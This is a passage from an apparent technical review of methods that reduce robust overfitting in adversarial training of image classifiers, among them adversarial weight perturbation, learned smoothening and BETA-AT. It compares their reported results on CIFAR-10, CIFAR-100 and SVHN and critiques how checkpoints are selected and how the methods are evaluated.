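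The 60.07% result was a record in 2021 for CIFAR-10 without outside data. CutMix also lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points on the ResNet-18, but raised it on all the Wide ResNets. A small network already has trouble fitting attacked images, and harder images may exceed its capacity. SVHN photographs often contain several digits, so pasting in a patch can make the label ambiguous.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

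PGD training asks the network to keep its loss low when an attacker changes the image. Wu and colleagues asked it to keep the loss low when the weights change as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each image has its own change $\delta_i$, but a single change $v$ to the weights is chosen to raise the average loss over the whole batch. The limit $\gamma$ on the size of $v$ is set relative to the norm of each layer's weights, because rescaling two neighbouring layers can change the size of their weights without changing a ReLU network's output. Values of 0.005 and 0.01 for $\gamma$ worked well, and they let a layer's weights move by at most about 1% of their norm.

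Each training step first runs PGD-10 on the images, then shifts the weights one step in the direction that raises the batch's loss. It computes the ordinary training gradient at the shifted weights, removes the shift, and applies the gradient to the original weights. Shifting the weights adds about 8% to the training time.

The reasoning is that a network which has memorised its training images depends on finely adjusted weights, so a small change to them raises the loss sharply. In Wu and colleagues' plain PGD run, the loss was barely sensitive to small changes in the weights up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and became much more sensitive afterwards. The direction of the change is essential, as random changes had no useful effect until they were more than half as large as the weights, and by then they made the network worse.

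Wu and colleagues tested a pre-activation ResNet-18 on three data sets. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20, with standard deviations over five runs below 0.4 points.

| Data set and limit | PGD training, best → final | With weight perturbation, best → final | Gain at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36% → 44.49% | 59.12% → 55.87% | 5.76 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.79% → 44.44% | 55.39% → 54.73% | 2.60 points |
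| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22% → 20.82% | 30.71% → 30.28% | 3.49 points |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.87% → 65.03% | 72.57% → 67.73% | 5.70 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.15% → 65.93% | 72.69% → 72.08% | 3.54 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.33% → 35.27% | 45.60% → 44.66% | 4.27 points |

In all six settings, the final score with weight perturbation is higher than the best score without it, so the method passes the strict test described above. The best checkpoints were chosen using the test images, but this affects both methods and could explain only a small part of the differences.

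On SVHN under the $\ell_2$ limit, weight perturbation improved both scores but widened the gap between them from 1.8 to 4.8 points. The method would look like a failure if only the gap were reported.

Under AutoAttack, weight perturbation raised the best score of a WRN-34-10 from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. The TRADES gain is probably overstated, because the 53.08% comes from Zhang and colleagues' released network, which was trained with lighter weight decay than Wu and colleagues used. Compared with the 53.83% that Pang and colleagues reported for TRADES with the heavier weight decay, the gain is about 2.3 points rather than 3.1. With extra unlabelled images, where there is little overfitting to remove, the gain was only 0.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

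### Learned smoothening

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined two of the ideas already described. They softened the training labels with the predictions of teacher networks (knowledge distillation) and averaged the weights. They tested the combination on five data sets with PGD training, TRADES and FGSM training.

The method uses two teachers, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. In the example commands that Chen and colleagues published with their code, the adversarial teacher's file name marks it as the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. The final network may then need no checkpoint selection, but only because its teacher's checkpoint was already selected. The method also requires a complete adversarial training run before the main one.

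Chen and colleagues began averaging at the first learning-rate cut, when overfitting normally starts. Dong, Liu and Shang found that with other starting epochs and decay rates, the combination of distillation and averaging no longer reliably prevented the decline. When they also tuned the distillation, the gap stayed close to zero under the same changes and robust accuracy was higher. Tuned distillation alone can also prevent the decline, as described earlier. The small gap in the original experiments is therefore weak evidence that both parts are necessary, or that the method would work with untuned settings on another data set.

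### BETA-AT

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the loss that the attacker maximises. PGD searches for the input change with the highest cross-entropy, but that change need not cause a misclassification. Suppose that, with ten classes, one change leaves the correct class at a probability of 0.11 and every other class just below 0.10. Another leaves the correct class at 0.49 and a single wrong class at 0.51. PGD would select the first because its loss is higher, about 2.2 against 0.7, although only the second causes a misclassification.

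Their attack, BETA, instead looks for the largest margin by which a wrong class can beat the correct one:

$$\max_{j \ne y}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big(z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the network's raw output for class $j$. Some permitted change causes an error exactly when this maximum is positive. BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful change. The network then trains on the changed image with the usual cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer optimise the same quantity. With ten classes, ten attack steps require 90 gradient calculations per image, nine times as many as PGD-10.

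The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with the best checkpoint chosen on validation images. PGD training, TRADES and MART all used ten attack steps.

| Training | PGD-40, best → final | Auto-PGD, best → final | Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.91% → 39.45% | 44.36% → 42.62% | 83.71% |
| TRADES | 47.76% → 42.92% | 43.34% → 41.33% | 81.64% |
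| MART | 48.41% → 41.55% | 45.00% → 42.90% | 78.80% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.32% → 44.12% | 85.37% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.20% → 48.70% | 45.27% → 45.25% | 82.11% |

Among the ten-step methods, BETA-AT has the highest final score under both attacks, by 1.2 to 2.8 points under Auto-PGD and 2.1 to 5.6 points under PGD-40. Its best score is nearly the same as that of PGD training under Auto-PGD and lower than those of all three baselines under PGD-40, but it has the highest clean accuracy. With 20 steps, its best scores are also the highest, though the margin under Auto-PGD is only 0.3 points and training uses 18 times as much attack computation as PGD-10.

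The final PGD-trained and MART networks both score higher under Auto-PGD than under PGD-40, although Auto-PGD is meant to be the stronger attack. The size of BETA-AT's advantage at the final checkpoint is therefore uncertain. The PGD baseline is also weak. Its best checkpoint reaches 46.74% under PGD-10 and 20-step BETA-AT reaches 49.96%, while Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network of similar size reached 53.1%.

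Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong loss in the attack. Their results show that a different attack can remove the decline, but weight perturbation nearly removes it on CIFAR-10 while keeping the cross-entropy attack. Their method, BETA-AT, also changes both the loss and the number of searches per image, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

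### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* presents a method that, like weight averaging, blends weights from successive epochs. On a ResNet-18, the method leaves only a small gap between the best and final scores. The evidence that it raises the best score is much stronger on two of the three data sets than on the third, apparently CIFAR-10. There, its 48.80% under AutoAttack is slightly below the score Pang and colleagues got from TRADES in 2020.

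Pan deals with catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of single-step training. The underlying method performs well in runs that do not collapse, but about half of them do. Pan added a guard that intervenes when a run is about to collapse, and none of the four guarded runs collapsed. In healthy runs the guard never came close to intervening, so it did not change their scores. The improvement therefore appears in neither column, and a reader can see it only by knowing how many runs failed.

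### When a flat curve is worth having

A method that raises robust accuracy only at the final checkpoint can still be useful when the data set is too small to spare validation images, or when researchers can't measure robust accuracy during training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. If robust accuracy stays level late in training, researchers can keep training to gain clean accuracy.

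The saving in computation is less certain. Checking 1,024 validation images after every epoch adds about 8% to the computation for PGD training, roughly as much as weight perturbation does. BETA-AT multiplies the computation for the training attack by nine, an increase many times larger than validation requires. Early stopping can reduce total computation, because training can end soon after robust accuracy peaks.

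There is also a good argument for trying to improve on early stopping. Wu and colleagues point out that at around epoch 100 the network's robust accuracy on its training images is only 60%, about 20 points below what it reaches by epoch 200, so stopping there leaves much of the training set unlearned. A method that lets the network keep learning without harming its performance on new images should achieve higher robust accuracy than early stopping, as weight perturbation and CutMix with averaging do. But such a gain would appear in the best column, so the argument is not a reason to favor a method that improves only the final column.

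A flat curve would most help people who cannot measure robust accuracy, but they also cannot check that their own curve is flat. They would have to trust that a result carries over from another data set and other settings, and it may not. Weight perturbation left a gap of less than a point on CIFAR-10 but three to five points on SVHN, and learned smoothening lost its effect when the averaging settings changed.
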